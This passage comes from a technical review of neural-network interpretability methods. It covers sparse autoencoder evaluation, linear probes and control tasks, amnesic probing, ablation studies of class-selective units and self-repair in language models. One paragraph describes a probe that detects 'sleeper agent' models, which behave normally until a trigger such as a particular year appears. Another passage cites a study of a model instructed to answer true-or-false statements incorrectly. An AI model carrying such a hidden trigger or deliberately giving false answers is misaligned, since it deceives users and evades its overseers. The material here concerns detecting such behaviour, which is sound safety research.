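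The study's experiment with artificial data is more persuasive. The researchers built activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others, and trained four types of SAE on them. Each reconstructed about 71% of the variation. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, almost all of them common, and the fourth recovered 43%. Real activations are more complicated, but the experiment shows that an SAE can score fairly well on reconstruction while missing most of the features that produced the data.

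### A control for each error

| Error | Control that would have caught it |
|---|---|
| The pattern belongs to one dataset | Label the component separately on several datasets, and do the same for random directions |
| The label fits only the strongest examples, or is too broad | Test new examples of the concept and near misses, at all levels of activation |
| The component follows a cue | Add the cue to text without the concept, and remove it from text with the concept |
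| Many features share the label | Test whether the label distinguishes the feature from similar ones |
| The score is high though nothing was learned | Repeat the whole procedure on a random network and with a random encoder |

Most of these controls take little compute compared with training an SAE, but distinguishing similar features takes more. McCann proposes taking two features that are often active together and finding texts that activate only one of them. A language model then uses the first feature's label to judge which texts activate that feature. If it does no better than chance, the label doesn't separate the two. With eight similar features and four pairs of texts for each, this takes about 32 times as many judgements as an ordinary check, and McCann has not yet tried it. McCann also suggests dividing a label's score by the number of features that share it, which takes less compute,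 but this penalty would be easy to avoid by adding any irrelevant word to make the label unique.

Of the two random comparisons in the last row, a random network tests whether a result depends on what the network learned, and a random encoder tests whether it depends on the particular features the SAE found. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) includes the second comparison. It uses SAE features to detect whether a language model has had supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on example answers. The signal was just as strong when random directions replaced the trained SAE's encoder, at 16.4 standard deviations from the level expected by chance, compared with 15.9 for the trained SAE. The paper therefore still claims that fine-tuning leaves a detectable trace, but does not treat that trace as evidence about SAE features. It tried only one set of random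 directions, so another set might give a somewhat different result.

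## Probes: information that can be read out but may not be used

To build a probe, researchers choose a concept, record a layer's activations on inputs with and without it, and train a small classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart, without changing the network. When they label a neuron or an SAE feature, they instead start with the component and guess the concept. The classifier that Radford and colleagues fitted to all 4,096 values in their review-writing network was a probe for sentiment.

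A linear probe gives each unit a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

Here h₁ to hₙ are the layer's activations and b is a constant. The probe predicts that the concept is present when the score is positive. The weights define a direction in activation space, and this direction becomes the candidate component.

Harding uses information theory to explain what a successful probe establishes. If Z is the concept label and h the activations, the information they share is

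I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

H(Z) is the uncertainty about the label Z, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the activations h. A probe's average cross-entropy loss cannot be lower than H(Z | h). If half of the inputs contain the concept, H(Z) is 1 bit, so a probe with a loss of 0.3 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.7 bits about the concept. If a probe fails, the information may still be present, because a better probe might find it.

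Being able to read a concept out of a network's activations is weak evidence that the network detects it, since the pixels of a photograph also carry information about whether it contains a dog. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that with enough data, a powerful enough probe can learn any task from activations that preserve the whole input. In that case the probe, rather than the network, may be detecting the concept. Even easily read information may be left over from earlier processing, as Barez and colleagues note, and later layers may never use it. If a probe can predict from a layer's activations whether a language model will refuse a request, Joshi and colleagues would accept that refusal is decodable there, but not that the layer computes refusal.

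A probe can be useful for detecting a behaviour whether or not its direction helps to cause that behaviour. Barez and colleagues describe a probe for "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger, such as a particular year, appears in the prompt. The probe's direction came from a small set of contrasting prompts, such as ones in which the model answers yes or no when asked if it is doing something dangerous. The probe detected the triggered behaviour with an area under the ROC curve above 0.99.

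### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang tested how much of a probe's accuracy comes from its own capacity to learn. They trained probes to read each word's part of speech, out of 45 possibilities, from ELMo, an early language model. They then trained the same kinds of probe on a control task, in which each word had a randomly chosen part of speech that stayed the same wherever it appeared. Grammar doesn't help predict these labels, so a probe has to recognise each word and memorise its label.

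A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the control labels, a gap of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a gap of 4.5 points, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units widened the gap to 16.6 points and lowered accuracy on the real labels by only 0.1 points.

Hewitt and Liang call this gap between a probe's accuracy on two sets of labels "selectivity". This is a different meaning from the one used earlier.

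Comparing layers by the gap between accuracy on the real task and on the control task can change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the gap was larger on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words may be easier to recognise from the first layer. If so, accuracy on the control task depends on the network as well as the probe.

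*Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports this problem with a method that reads out properties by prompting the model. The method scored 74.48% on a control task for parts of speech, only 19.80 points below its score on the real labels. This made it the least selective method in the comparison, although the paper's other tests had indicated the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that random labels cannot be in the representation, because each label is tied to a particular word and the network represents words. A small gap between the two scores is therefore a reason for caution, but it does not prove that the accuracy comes entirely from the probe.

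Researchers still use control tasks, and some now design them to rule out a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether copying a state from a model's step-by-step reasoning into another run would succeed. Copying earlier states succeeds more often, so a probe could do well using only a state's position. One control shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes did better on the real labels, by an average of 0.284 in area under the ROC curve for one language model and 0.263 for another, so position alone does not explain their performance.

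### Amnesic probing

A control task can show that a probe reads information from the network, but not that the network uses it. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested for use by removing the decoded information and checking whether the network's behaviour changed.

Removing only the direction that a probe found can leave the same information elsewhere in the activations, so it doesn't reliably test whether the network uses that information. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives an example with two activations that both equal the label y, so that h = (y, y). Suppose the probe reads the first one. Setting it to zero leaves (0, y), and a new probe can read y perfectly from the second. The network's performance collapses if it relies on the first activation, even though y is still available, but doesn't change if it relies on the second, even though it uses y.

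Elazar and colleagues therefore used a method called iterative nullspace projection:

1. Train a linear probe for the property.
2. Remove the part of the activations that lies along the probe's directions. For a single direction w, this replaces h with h − [(h · w) / (w · w)] w.
3. Train a new probe on what remains, and repeat until the probes do no better than guessing the most common label.

The researchers removed the directions encoding a property from BERT's final representations and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. As one control, they removed the same number of random directions instead. As another, they supplied the correct labels for the missing property and retrained the later layers, to see whether losing that property could explain the drop in accuracy.

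When BERT could see the words it was predicting, it got 94.1% of them right. Removing information about detailed parts of speech reduced this to 12.3%, compared with 56.5% after random removal. Probes could also tell where phrases began, with 85.1% accuracy compared with 59.3% for guessing. But removing this information barely changed BERT's accuracy on that dataset, which was 94.0% before and 94.2% after. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT had already used the information at an earlier stage.

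That result depends on whether the target words are hidden. When they were, as they mostly are in BERT's training, removing information about where phrases begin lowered performance by 0.8 points and removing information about where they end lowered it by 1.5, slightly more than random removal did. Elazar and colleagues also found almost no correlation between how accurately probes read a property and how much removing it lowered performance. But they tested only six properties, so they could easily have missed a fairly strong correlation.

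A bigger problem is that the method removes so much. For detailed parts of speech, it removed 585 directions from a layer with 768 dimensions. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment for three properties. They also tried mean projection, which removes only one direction per label, the one from the average of all other words to the average of words with that label. The table gives BERT's accuracy in per cent after each removal and, in brackets, its accuracy after removing the same number of random directions.

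| Property removed | Original experiment | Repeat, same method | Repeat, mean projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 7.1 (12.3) | 8.7 (4.7) | 79.5 (94.0) |
| Detailed parts of speech | 12.3 (56.5) | 14.6 (4.9) | 65.4 (93.9) |
| Broad parts of speech | 61.9 (89.7) | 73.0 (90.2) | 86.9 (94.1) |

With the original method, removing random directions reduced accuracy more than removing the targeted ones for two of the three properties, so the drop in accuracy is not evidence that BERT used those two. With mean projection, removing 45 random directions barely reduced accuracy, but removing the 45 linked to detailed parts of speech reduced it by 29 points. LEACE, another precise method, gave similar results. BERT seems to use parts of speech, but much less than the original 82-point drop suggested.

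Removing too little can be just as misleading. Jiang trained small networks on tasks such as tracking whether a string has so far contained an odd or even number of ones. On this task and one about the order of operations, removing a single probe direction reduced accuracy by at most 4.9%. Removing directions repeatedly eliminated 78% to 98% of the accuracy above chance in nine of ten combinations of task and network, while removing random sets of the same size eliminated at most 3.9%. In one training run of the tenth combination, a new probe did barely better than chance after 23 directions had been removed, yet the network performed as well as before. The network may have relied on information in a form that linear probes cannot read, which this kind of removal can leave intact.

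### Good decoders that the network can do without

In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) compared how well a class could be decoded from groups of units with the effect of removing those units. They tested four image classifiers, using 50 image classes in AlexNet and eight in each of the others. For each class and layer, they divided the units into 16 equal groups according to how strongly they favoured the class over others and how active they were overall. They trained a probe on each group, then silenced the groups one at a time and counted how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking.

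The best probes came from groups that strongly favoured the class and from groups that strongly favoured other classes. Silencing many of these groups had little or no effect. Silencing the group that was both highly selective for the class and highly active did the most damage. In one layer of AlexNet, it moved "bookcase" down nearly 300 places. Other groups also mattered in two of the networks.

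The way Hayne and colleagues removed units may explain part of this mismatch. A probe can use a unit that is silent for one kind of bird but fires for everything else. But setting that unit to zero changes nothing on pictures of that bird, which were the only pictures used to score that class. Making the unit fire on those pictures might have lowered the score substantially. The experiment is therefore good evidence that decoding accuracy does not predict the damage from silencing, but weaker evidence that the network does not use the units.

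Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe that used the activations of Gemma-2-9B to predict whether a statement was true. They had instructed this language model to answer "True" or "False" incorrectly. They ranked SAE features by how closely each aligned with the probe's direction, and separately by how sensitive Gemma's answer was to each. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

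Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists changed 13% of answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe changed about 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. Some of this difference is unsurprising, because the sensitivity ranking already reflects Gemma's answers. The difference was also smaller, at 12.2% against 8.5%, when Tiwari and colleagues chose features using half of the statements and tested them on the other half. Still, the features that contributed most to the probe's direction were mostly not the ones that affected Gemma's answers most.

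How much a model uses the information that a probe can decode also varies between models. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) decoded hierarchical relations between concepts from all four models it tested. The directions it found had a fairly strong influence on which words two Llama models predicted, but often only a weak influence in Qwen3 14B.

### When a component fires wrongly

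Harding proposes a way to test each of the three conditions for representing a property: information, use and the possibility of misrepresentation. Harding offers these conditions as building blocks for a theory, not as a strict definition.

A probe that succeeds on new inputs shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. To test whether the model uses it, researchers reduce the information available to every plausible probe, leave other properties alone, and check whether the output gets worse in the way they would expect if the model relied on that information. Suppose a model continues "The man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1% of the time. If it used information about whether the subject is singular, removing that information should bring the two closer to 50% each. A switch to 99% "was" and 1% "were" would not count as evidence of use,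 because the model would still produce the singular verb just as often.

Researchers test for misrepresentation by correcting the activations and checking whether the output improves. In Harding's example, BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, perhaps because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. Researchers would change the activations so that probes classify "waltzes" as a noun, changing as little else as possible. If the explanation is right, BERT should then assign a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical.

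This suggests a two-step test for any supposed detector:

1. Find inputs on which the component fires although the concept is absent. Check whether the network behaves as though the concept were present more often than it does on similar inputs where the component stays silent.
2. Set the component to its usual value for inputs without the concept, and check whether the mistake disappears.

The first step, like choice probability, measures only association. Suppose that units A, B and C in our toy network all fire on a neutral review, and the network misclassifies it as a complaint. All three units pass the first step, even though C is disconnected. Resetting C does not correct the mistake, but neither does resetting A or B alone, because under the OR rule either one is enough to produce the "complaint" label.

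Sometimes a component seems to fire wrongly, yet the network still behaves correctly. Other components may have outweighed it, or the firing may not have been an error. The second possibility raises Jerry Fodor's "disjunction problem", which *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) discusses for neural networks. A unit that fires for dogs and for some foxes could be a dog detector that makes mistakes, or a detector of "dogs or certain foxes" that makes none. We cannot tell which description is better by counting the unit's firings. *The Concept of Representation in ML* says that we also have to consider what the unit does in the larger system. If its firing makes the network call a fox a dog, "dog" explains both the network's successes and its mistakes. If the network uses the unit to recognise furry animals and still labels the fox correctly, "dog" is probably too narrow.

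### Does a representation have to be capable of error?

*Representation in large language models* objects to tying representation to success and failure. Someone with an accurate map of Toronto will reliably get lost if they align its compass the wrong way round. The paper proposes four conditions that do not mention error. An internal state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables behaviour that still works when circumstances change slightly, and the state plays a causal role in that behaviour. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also doubts that the misrepresentation condition helps to determine what a state represents, though it says a good theory of content should allow for misrepresentation.

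The objection seems right about the definition, and it also matters for experiments. A language model that follows an instruction to lie may need an accurate representation of the truth to choose a wrong answer. A wrong output therefore doesn't show that a component has misfired. To check for that, researchers need to compare the component's activation with the true label of the input.

Testing for misrepresentation provides useful evidence whichever definition we use. When a dog detector activates on a dog and the network outputs "dog", the output could depend on the detector or on other signs of the dog. When the detector activates on a fox, researchers can check whether the network still outputs "dog" and whether resetting the detector changes the output. The results can help show whether the network relies on the detector or on other signs of the animal.

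## Removing a component: what ablation shows about necessity

To test whether a network needs a particular neuron or feature, researchers ablate it by overwriting its activation, then see what the network can no longer do. Ablation resembles a lesion, except that researchers can undo it and repeat the test on the same inputs. Probing methods don't test individual components this way; a probe can show that a layer carries information about a concept, and amnesic probing can remove that information from the whole layer.

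A typical ablation has five steps:

1. Choose the component and the behaviour it supposedly supports, such as recognising bedrooms.
2. Run the network on test inputs and measure that behaviour.
3. Run it again on the same inputs, but replace the component's activation with a value that does not depend on the current input. Let the later layers respond to the change.
4. Compare the two runs.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with randomly chosen components that are similar in number, activity and position.

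If removing the chosen component harms a behaviour much more than removing random components does, the network probably needs that component for that behaviour under the conditions tested. The choices made at each step of the test can change the result.

### What to put in the component's place

To ablate a component, researchers usually replace its activation with zero, with its average over a dataset, or with its value on another input (resample ablation). Setting an activation to zero can give later layers a value that never occurred in training, as it would for a unit that always stays between 4.9 and 5.1.

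Replacing a unit's output with its average is not always safer than setting it to zero. When Morcos and colleagues removed growing numbers of units from image classifiers, averages did more damage than zeros. The units' outputs in these networks cannot go below zero, and many were probably zero on most images, so zero may have been the more typical value. Resampling uses values that the component really takes, but the result depends on which other input they come from. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, drew replacements from 15 other prompts and found that the effects varied substantially between prompts.

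Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all of these replacements on one scale. They test language models on pairs of statements, one true and one false, that otherwise have the same wording. Let a be the component's activation on the statement under test, a′ its activation on the partner statement, and m the midpoint between them. A replacement value v then has the dose

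λ = 2(v − m) / (a − a′)

A dose of 1 leaves the component unchanged. A dose of 0 removes the difference between its values on true and false statements, and a dose of −1 gives it the value it has on the opposite statement. If a neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, m is 2.

| Replacement value | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
|---|---|---|
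| 2, the midpoint | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5, an average over some dataset | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 | −2 | 2 |
| 3, from another true statement | 1 | −1 |

Setting this neuron to zero pushes it further towards "false" than a real false statement would, instead of removing its signal. This makes the signal wrong on the true statement and strengthens the already correct signal on the false one. A researcher who averaged over both statements might see little change and conclude that the neuron hardly mattered. Reporting the replacement value together with the component's normal range would let readers check for this problem.

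### What to measure, and what to compare it with

Ablation can show that a network needs a component only if the measured behaviour is the network's own. *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) removed a direction running from negative to positive emotion from three language models. Accuracy at classifying the sentiment of film reviews fell by 5 to 37 percentage points, while removing random directions barely changed it. But the researchers measured the accuracy of a separate classifier, which they had trained on the unaltered activations of the same layer. The experiment therefore shows that the classifier relied on the direction, but not whether the models' own answers would have become less accurate without it.

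*Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) set the top-ranked neurons in each layer to zero and measured how far the model's activations still pointed along an emotion direction. Removing two to four neurons per layer lowered this score sharply, and removing up to 128 barely changed it further. A few neurons seem to contribute most of what neurons add to that direction, but the paper did not measure whether the text became less emotional.

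*Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) measures the model's own choice between two answer words. Removing a set of emotion directions lowered accuracy on tweets by 9.33 points in a model with 0.5 billion parameters and by 9.67 points in one with 3 billion. Removing seven random directions lowered it by 0.78 and 0.46 points, respectively.

The comparison with random directions is less demanding than it looks, because in a layer with 1,000 dimensions, seven random directions contain on average only 0.7% of an activation's squared length. Directions that researchers derive from the model's own activations usually contain more, so removing them disturbs the network more, whatever they represent. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* therefore adds a second control, in which the random removals take away an equal amount of activation. It also finds that the emotion directions overlap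 substantially with directions for sentiment, so some of the loss may not be specific to emotion. Removing random directions can't test this possibility.

### Removing an SAE feature

Ablating an SAE feature needs an extra precaution, because the SAE reconstructs the network's activations imperfectly. Let h be a layer's activations and z the activations of the SAE's features. The reconstruction is b + Dz, where the columns of D are the features' directions and b is a constant. The reconstruction error is

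e = h − (b + Dz)

To remove a feature, researchers set its entry in z to zero, which gives z′. If they then put b + Dz′ back into the network, they have made two changes at once, because they have removed the feature and also thrown away e. The fully trained SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues tested on one layer of Gemma-2-2B missed about 15% of the variation in the activations, so the second change can be large. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, recommend adding the error back:

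h′ = b + Dz′ + e = h + D(z′ − z)

Suppose h is (5, 2), the SAE reconstructs it as (4.5, 1.8), and a dog feature contributes (2, 0) to the reconstruction. Removing the feature from the reconstruction gives (2.5, 1.8). Adding back the reconstruction error of (0.5, 0.2) gives (3, 2), which differs from the original only by the feature's contribution. Researchers can check their procedure with a null edit, in which z′ = z. The formula then returns h exactly, so any change in the network's behaviour must come from a mistake in the set-up.

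Even with the error kept, the edited activations may still be ones the network would not normally produce. Keeping the error also leaves in place any information about dogs that the SAE failed to capture, so a small effect is weak evidence that the network does not use the concept.

Two common faults of SAEs also complicate ablation results. An SAE may split a concept across several features, so removing one of them understates the concept's role. A specialised feature may also absorb a broader concept. If a feature for dachshunds also carries the information that the animal is a dog, removing it could damage more than the recognition of dachshunds.

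### The dispute over class-selective units

Starting in 2018, several groups used ablation to test whether image classifiers rely on units that respond mainly to one class of image. Their conclusions seemed to conflict, largely because the groups asked different questions.

Morcos and colleagues removed units one at a time from three kinds of network: a small one for handwritten digits, an 11-layer one for the ten classes of small pictures in CIFAR-10, and a 50-layer one for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. They compared each unit's class selectivity index with how much the network's overall error rose when they removed it. For the digits, the correlation was only 0.095. For CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so removing the more selective units tended to do less harm. Most of this negative relationship came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In the ImageNet network too,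 removing selective units was no more harmful than removing others.

The results were similar when they replaced the index with mutual information, which also counts a unit's information about several classes. They suggested that highly selective units might even harm a network, and that studying these units to understand networks might mislead researchers.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy was the wrong measure of a unit's importance. If a network distinguishes 365 classes and its accuracy on only one of them falls by 50 points, overall accuracy falls by just 50/365, or about 0.14 points. They removed units from networks trained to recognise objects or places and measured accuracy for each class separately.

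One unit in a place-recognition network responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23% and on bedrooms by 15%. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50%. For more than half of the units in the same layer, removal lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10%.

Picking the worst-hit of 365 classes exaggerates the damage somewhat. If removing a harmless unit changed each class's accuracy at random by about 1.5 points, the largest fall would typically be about 4.5 points. Zhou and colleagues tested for this by removing random directions instead of units. The worst-hit class usually lost less accuracy than when a unit was removed, so choosing the largest of many changes does not fully explain the damage from removing units.

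Removing more selective units tended to cause larger drops in their worst-hit class, but it was harder to predict which class that would be. A classifier given a unit's selectivity for every class predicted the worst-hit one correctly for 38% of units, far better than guessing among 365 classes. A unit that detects an object will matter to several kinds of place, as the bed unit did, so the class it responds to most need not be the one that depends on it most.

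Zhou and colleagues also confirmed the earlier finding that selectivity does not predict a large loss of overall accuracy. The two results are compatible, and together they are a reason not to judge a selective unit by its effect on accuracy averaged over hundreds of classes.

#### Training networks to be less selective

Removing a unit from a finished network cannot show whether the network had to develop selective units in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, tested this by changing what networks were rewarded for during training:

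training loss = classification loss − α × average selectivity index

Training minimises the loss, so a negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it. The penalty and reward don't apply to the output layer, because its units have to be selective.

In an 18-layer network trained on a smaller version of ImageNet, a moderate penalty on selectivity reduced average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.57% to 53.60%. A stronger penalty reduced selectivity to 0.12 and left accuracy about the same as with no penalty. In a CIFAR-10 network, a penalty reduced selectivity by a factor of about 20 and accuracy by only about 2%. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy even at the smallest setting tested, and a strong reward cut the first network's accuracy to about 25%.

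The penalty might have moved selectivity from single units to directions that combine several units, rather than removing it. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched for the most selective directions and found that these also became less selective as the penalty grew, except in the last two convolutional layers, where their selectivity hardly changed. The penalty seems to have removed selective units more thoroughly than selective directions. This matters because many claims about detectors now concern directions.

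The experiment is strong evidence that these networks can classify images well without highly selective units. But a network trained with the penalty could have learned a different solution, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether an ordinary network relies on a particular unit, such as its bed unit.

#### When selective units matter

In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) investigated why networks develop selective units if they can do without them. They followed 50-layer networks through 90 epochs (passes through the training images) of training on ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch. It then fell within a few epochs in the early and middle layers but stayed high in the last group of layers.

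At several points in training, they removed units in order of selectivity, most selective first, and compared this with removing units in random order. In two of the three groups of early and middle layers, removing selective units did clearly more damage in the first epochs than later on, but even then, removing units at random did more damage. In the last group of layers, removing the most selective units did more damage than random removal throughout training.

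Ranadive and colleagues also penalised selectivity in the early and middle layers. A strong penalty from the start significantly lowered the network's final accuracy, but the same penalty from the second epoch did almost no harm. They conclude that networks need selective units briefly while learning begins, and that many of those in a finished network are left over from that time. This fits the results, though such a strong penalty might also disrupt a new network in ways that have little to do with selectivity. A weak penalty made little difference even from the start, and rewarding selectivity in the first epochs did not help.

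| Study | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Morcos and colleagues | Do more selective units matter more to overall performance? | Generally not |
| Zhou and colleagues | Does removing one unit harm particular classes? | Often, and sometimes severely |
| Leavitt and Morcos | Can networks learn to classify well with much less selective units? | Yes |
| Ranadive and colleagues | Does it matter when in training selective units are present? | Yes, mainly in the first epoch |

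All four answers could be true of the same kind of network. A network might need selective units to start learning, keep some of them afterwards, and depend on one of them to recognise bedrooms. Removing that unit would still have little effect on the network's average accuracy, and a second network could learn to recognise bedrooms without such a unit.

#### From selective units in general to particular components

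Recent studies usually test whether a specific component matters for a specific behaviour, rather than whether selective units matter in general, and they measure other behaviours for comparison. For example, *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) tested neurons in an audio model that responded to particular classes of sound. On a set of emotional speech recordings, switching off the targeted neurons lowered accuracy for anger and happiness and changed accuracy for the other classes only slightly. Switching off randomly chosen neurons had smaller effects, scattered across the classes.

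In four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Ahmad and colleagues found one or two neurons that strongly influenced whether the model called a statement true or false. Replacing these neurons' values with those from the opposite statement shrank the gap between the models' scores for right and wrong answers by 53% to 57%.

They describe this as the neurons' share of the effect, which probably overstates their share. Swapping the values removes evidence for the right answer and also adds evidence for the wrong one. If the effect is proportional to the size of the change, removing the neurons' signal without reversing it would shrink the gap by only about 27%, which is still a large effect for one or two neurons.

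### The sentiment neuron, reconsidered

The sentiment neuron that Radford and colleagues found in 2017 is a well-known example of a selective unit whose removal seems to have almost no effect. A classifier retrained without it was about as accurate. Donnelly and Roegiest removed neurons cumulatively, starting with those that had the largest weights in the classifier. The remaining neurons did at least as well as the sentiment neuron alone until only about 100 of the 4,096 were left.

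But retraining lets a classifier learn to use other neurons, so we can ask three separate questions about removing the neuron:

- Can a new classifier manage without it? Donnelly and Roegiest show that it can.
- Did the original classifier rely on it? To test this, researchers would remove the neuron without retraining. Accuracy could fall much further, since the original classifier gave this neuron a large weight.
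- Does the network rely on it when writing reviews? To test this, they would have to change the neuron inside the network, for example after it had read the opening of a hostile review, and see whether the rest of the review stayed hostile.

The third test is the most direct test of whether the network needs the neuron, but neither paper reports it. Choosing a replacement value would be awkward. The neuron's average lies between its two clusters of values, where its value rarely falls. A value from a randomly chosen review would be more natural, but about half the time it would indicate the same sentiment as the value it replaced.

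The sentiment neuron is now mainly of historical interest. *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* finds that a single direction captures most of the information about sentiment in a range of language models, and that intervening on this direction affects how the models handle simple tasks and real film reviews. A direction can combine many neurons, so we can't infer the effect of removing the direction from results for one neuron in the 2017 network.

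### How other components hide a role

The neurons in the 2017 network overlap, and this kind of redundancy makes ablation understate what a component does. Leavitt and Morcos consider redundancy a possible reason why single-unit studies disagree. They report that *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) agreed with Morcos and colleagues about removing single units, but found signs that selectivity was beneficial when units were removed cumulatively.

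Dropout is a training method designed to create redundancy. It switches off a random selection of units at each training step, so the network cannot depend too much on any one of them. When Zhou and colleagues applied it to one layer, removing any single unit from that layer did much less harm to the class most affected by the removal. The layer as a whole was still important, but its information about each class was spread over more units.

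Language models can partly make up for a removed component even without such training. McGrath and colleagues studied a model with 7 billion parameters as it completed factual statements, such as which sport a person plays. They measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is how much the layer's output adds to the score of the model's preferred next word if later layers do not respond to it. The total effect is how much that score changes when researchers replace the layer's output and let the later layers respond.

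Removing a layer should also disrupt the layers that use its output, so we would expect the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect. For most prompts and layers, it was smaller. In one example, after McGrath and colleagues replaced the output of attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed more. Some later layers that normally lower the preferred word's score also lowered it less. They named this compensation the Hydra effect and noted that it was only partial on average. The model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't explain the compensation.

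#### Backups and brakes

Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair often occurs because a later component has less to suppress, rather than because a backup switches on when the main component fails. Suppose component A adds 10 points to the right answer's score, and a later component B always subtracts 60% of whatever A adds, leaving a net contribution of 4 points. If we remove A, B has nothing left to subtract, so the score falls by 4 points instead of 10. B appears to have made up the other 6 points, although it is still following the same rule.

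A true backup could give the same result. Suppose A adds 10 points, and an inactive component C starts adding 6 points once A's signal falls below a certain level. Removing A then lowers the score by only 4 points. Weakening A gradually can distinguish the two cases. The score falls in a straight line if there is a brake, but with a backup like C, it falls until C switches on and then jumps.

Ahmad and colleagues ran this kind of test by varying the dose to their true-or-false neurons and measuring how much each of 81 later components supported the model's answer:

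support = baseline + γ × λ

A component with a negative γ acts as a brake: it opposes the answer more when the main neurons support the answer more strongly. Of the 81 components, 52 were reliably brakes, 16 reliably supported the main neurons, and 13 showed no reliable relationship. Straight lines fitted to three doses predicted the response at two intermediate doses fairly well, explaining 65% to 91% of the variation depending on the model.

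This is good evidence that much apparent self-repair in these models comes from opposition that already exists in the intact network. The proportion of components that act as brakes may differ among other components, because the researchers selected ones whose outputs promote or suppress words for truth or falsity. The results at intermediate doses also don't rule out a gentle curve. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) had earlier concluded that self-repair is noisy and probably has no single explanation, which may still be true of other tasks.

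In the brake example, 10 points and 4 points are both correct measures of A's importance. If researchers remove A while holding B at its original value, the loss is 10 points. This is A's direct effect, and it is the relevant number for a claim about what A contributes. If they remove A and let the network respond, the loss is 4 points, which is the relevant number for a claim that A is necessary.

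### How general damage creates a role

Ablation can also make a component look more important than it is. Silencing a brain area called Nif disrupted finches' songs, although Nif probably does not store or compute them. An artificial network can fail for similar reasons when an ablation puts it into a state that its later layers cannot handle. Trying several replacement values helps check for this. If setting a component to zero ruins the behaviour but substituting its values from other inputs does not, the unusual value probably caused the failure.

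Comparing the effects of replacing a component with zero and with its average can also reveal that the network needs the component even though it carries no information. In our earlier toy network, setting unit D to zero always switches the output off. But D is 1 for every review, so replacing it with its average changes nothing.

Measuring several behaviours helps show whether the damage is specific. If removing a supposed dog detector makes a network worse at recognising everything, the removal may have disrupted the network generally, or the component may have several jobs. If only dog recognition suffers, general disruption is much less likely. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that wider damage weakens the claim that an effect is specific but does not disprove the effect itself.

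### Removing components together

To test for redundancy, researchers can remove two components separately and then together:

extra loss = loss without A and B − loss without A − loss without B

Suppose that removing A lowers accuracy by 1 point, removing B lowers it by 2, and removing both lowers it by 30. The joint loss is 27 points more than the sum of the separate losses, which suggests that each component can largely compensate for the loss of the other. In the toy network, this extra loss is as large as possible under the OR rule and negative under the AND rule, because under AND, removing either unit alone already causes the full loss.

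Removing more components also disturbs the network more, so the effect of a joint ablation may again come from general damage. Removing random sets of the same size helps to check for this. Zhou and colleagues removed units one after another, each time choosing the one whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Removing five units lowered the class's accuracy by 28% on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40%. Removing random sets of units made almost no difference. This shows that a class can depend heavily on a few units. But the researchers chose those units by how much their removal reduced accuracy, rather than by their selectivity, so this does not show that selective units were responsible.

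*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) uses a stricter control when searching for backup heads, which are attention heads that become more important when others are removed. It removes three heads that normally do a task, then looks for these backups. To check that their growth in importance is not just a reaction to damage, it searches 5,000 random sets of three heads and keeps the 16 that best match the original set in depth, in how much their removal hurts the task, and in how far it shifts the model's output. Removing these sets did not reveal the backups, so the backups' growth in importance depended on which heads were removed, not just on how badly the model was doing.

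It also tested whether rescaling could explain the growth. Language models rescale their activations at each layer, so removing one component can automatically increase the effect of the others. With the scaling held fixed, the known backups kept about 80% of their growth, while other heads' growth largely disappeared. The area under the curve for picking out the backups rose from 0.941 to 0.983.

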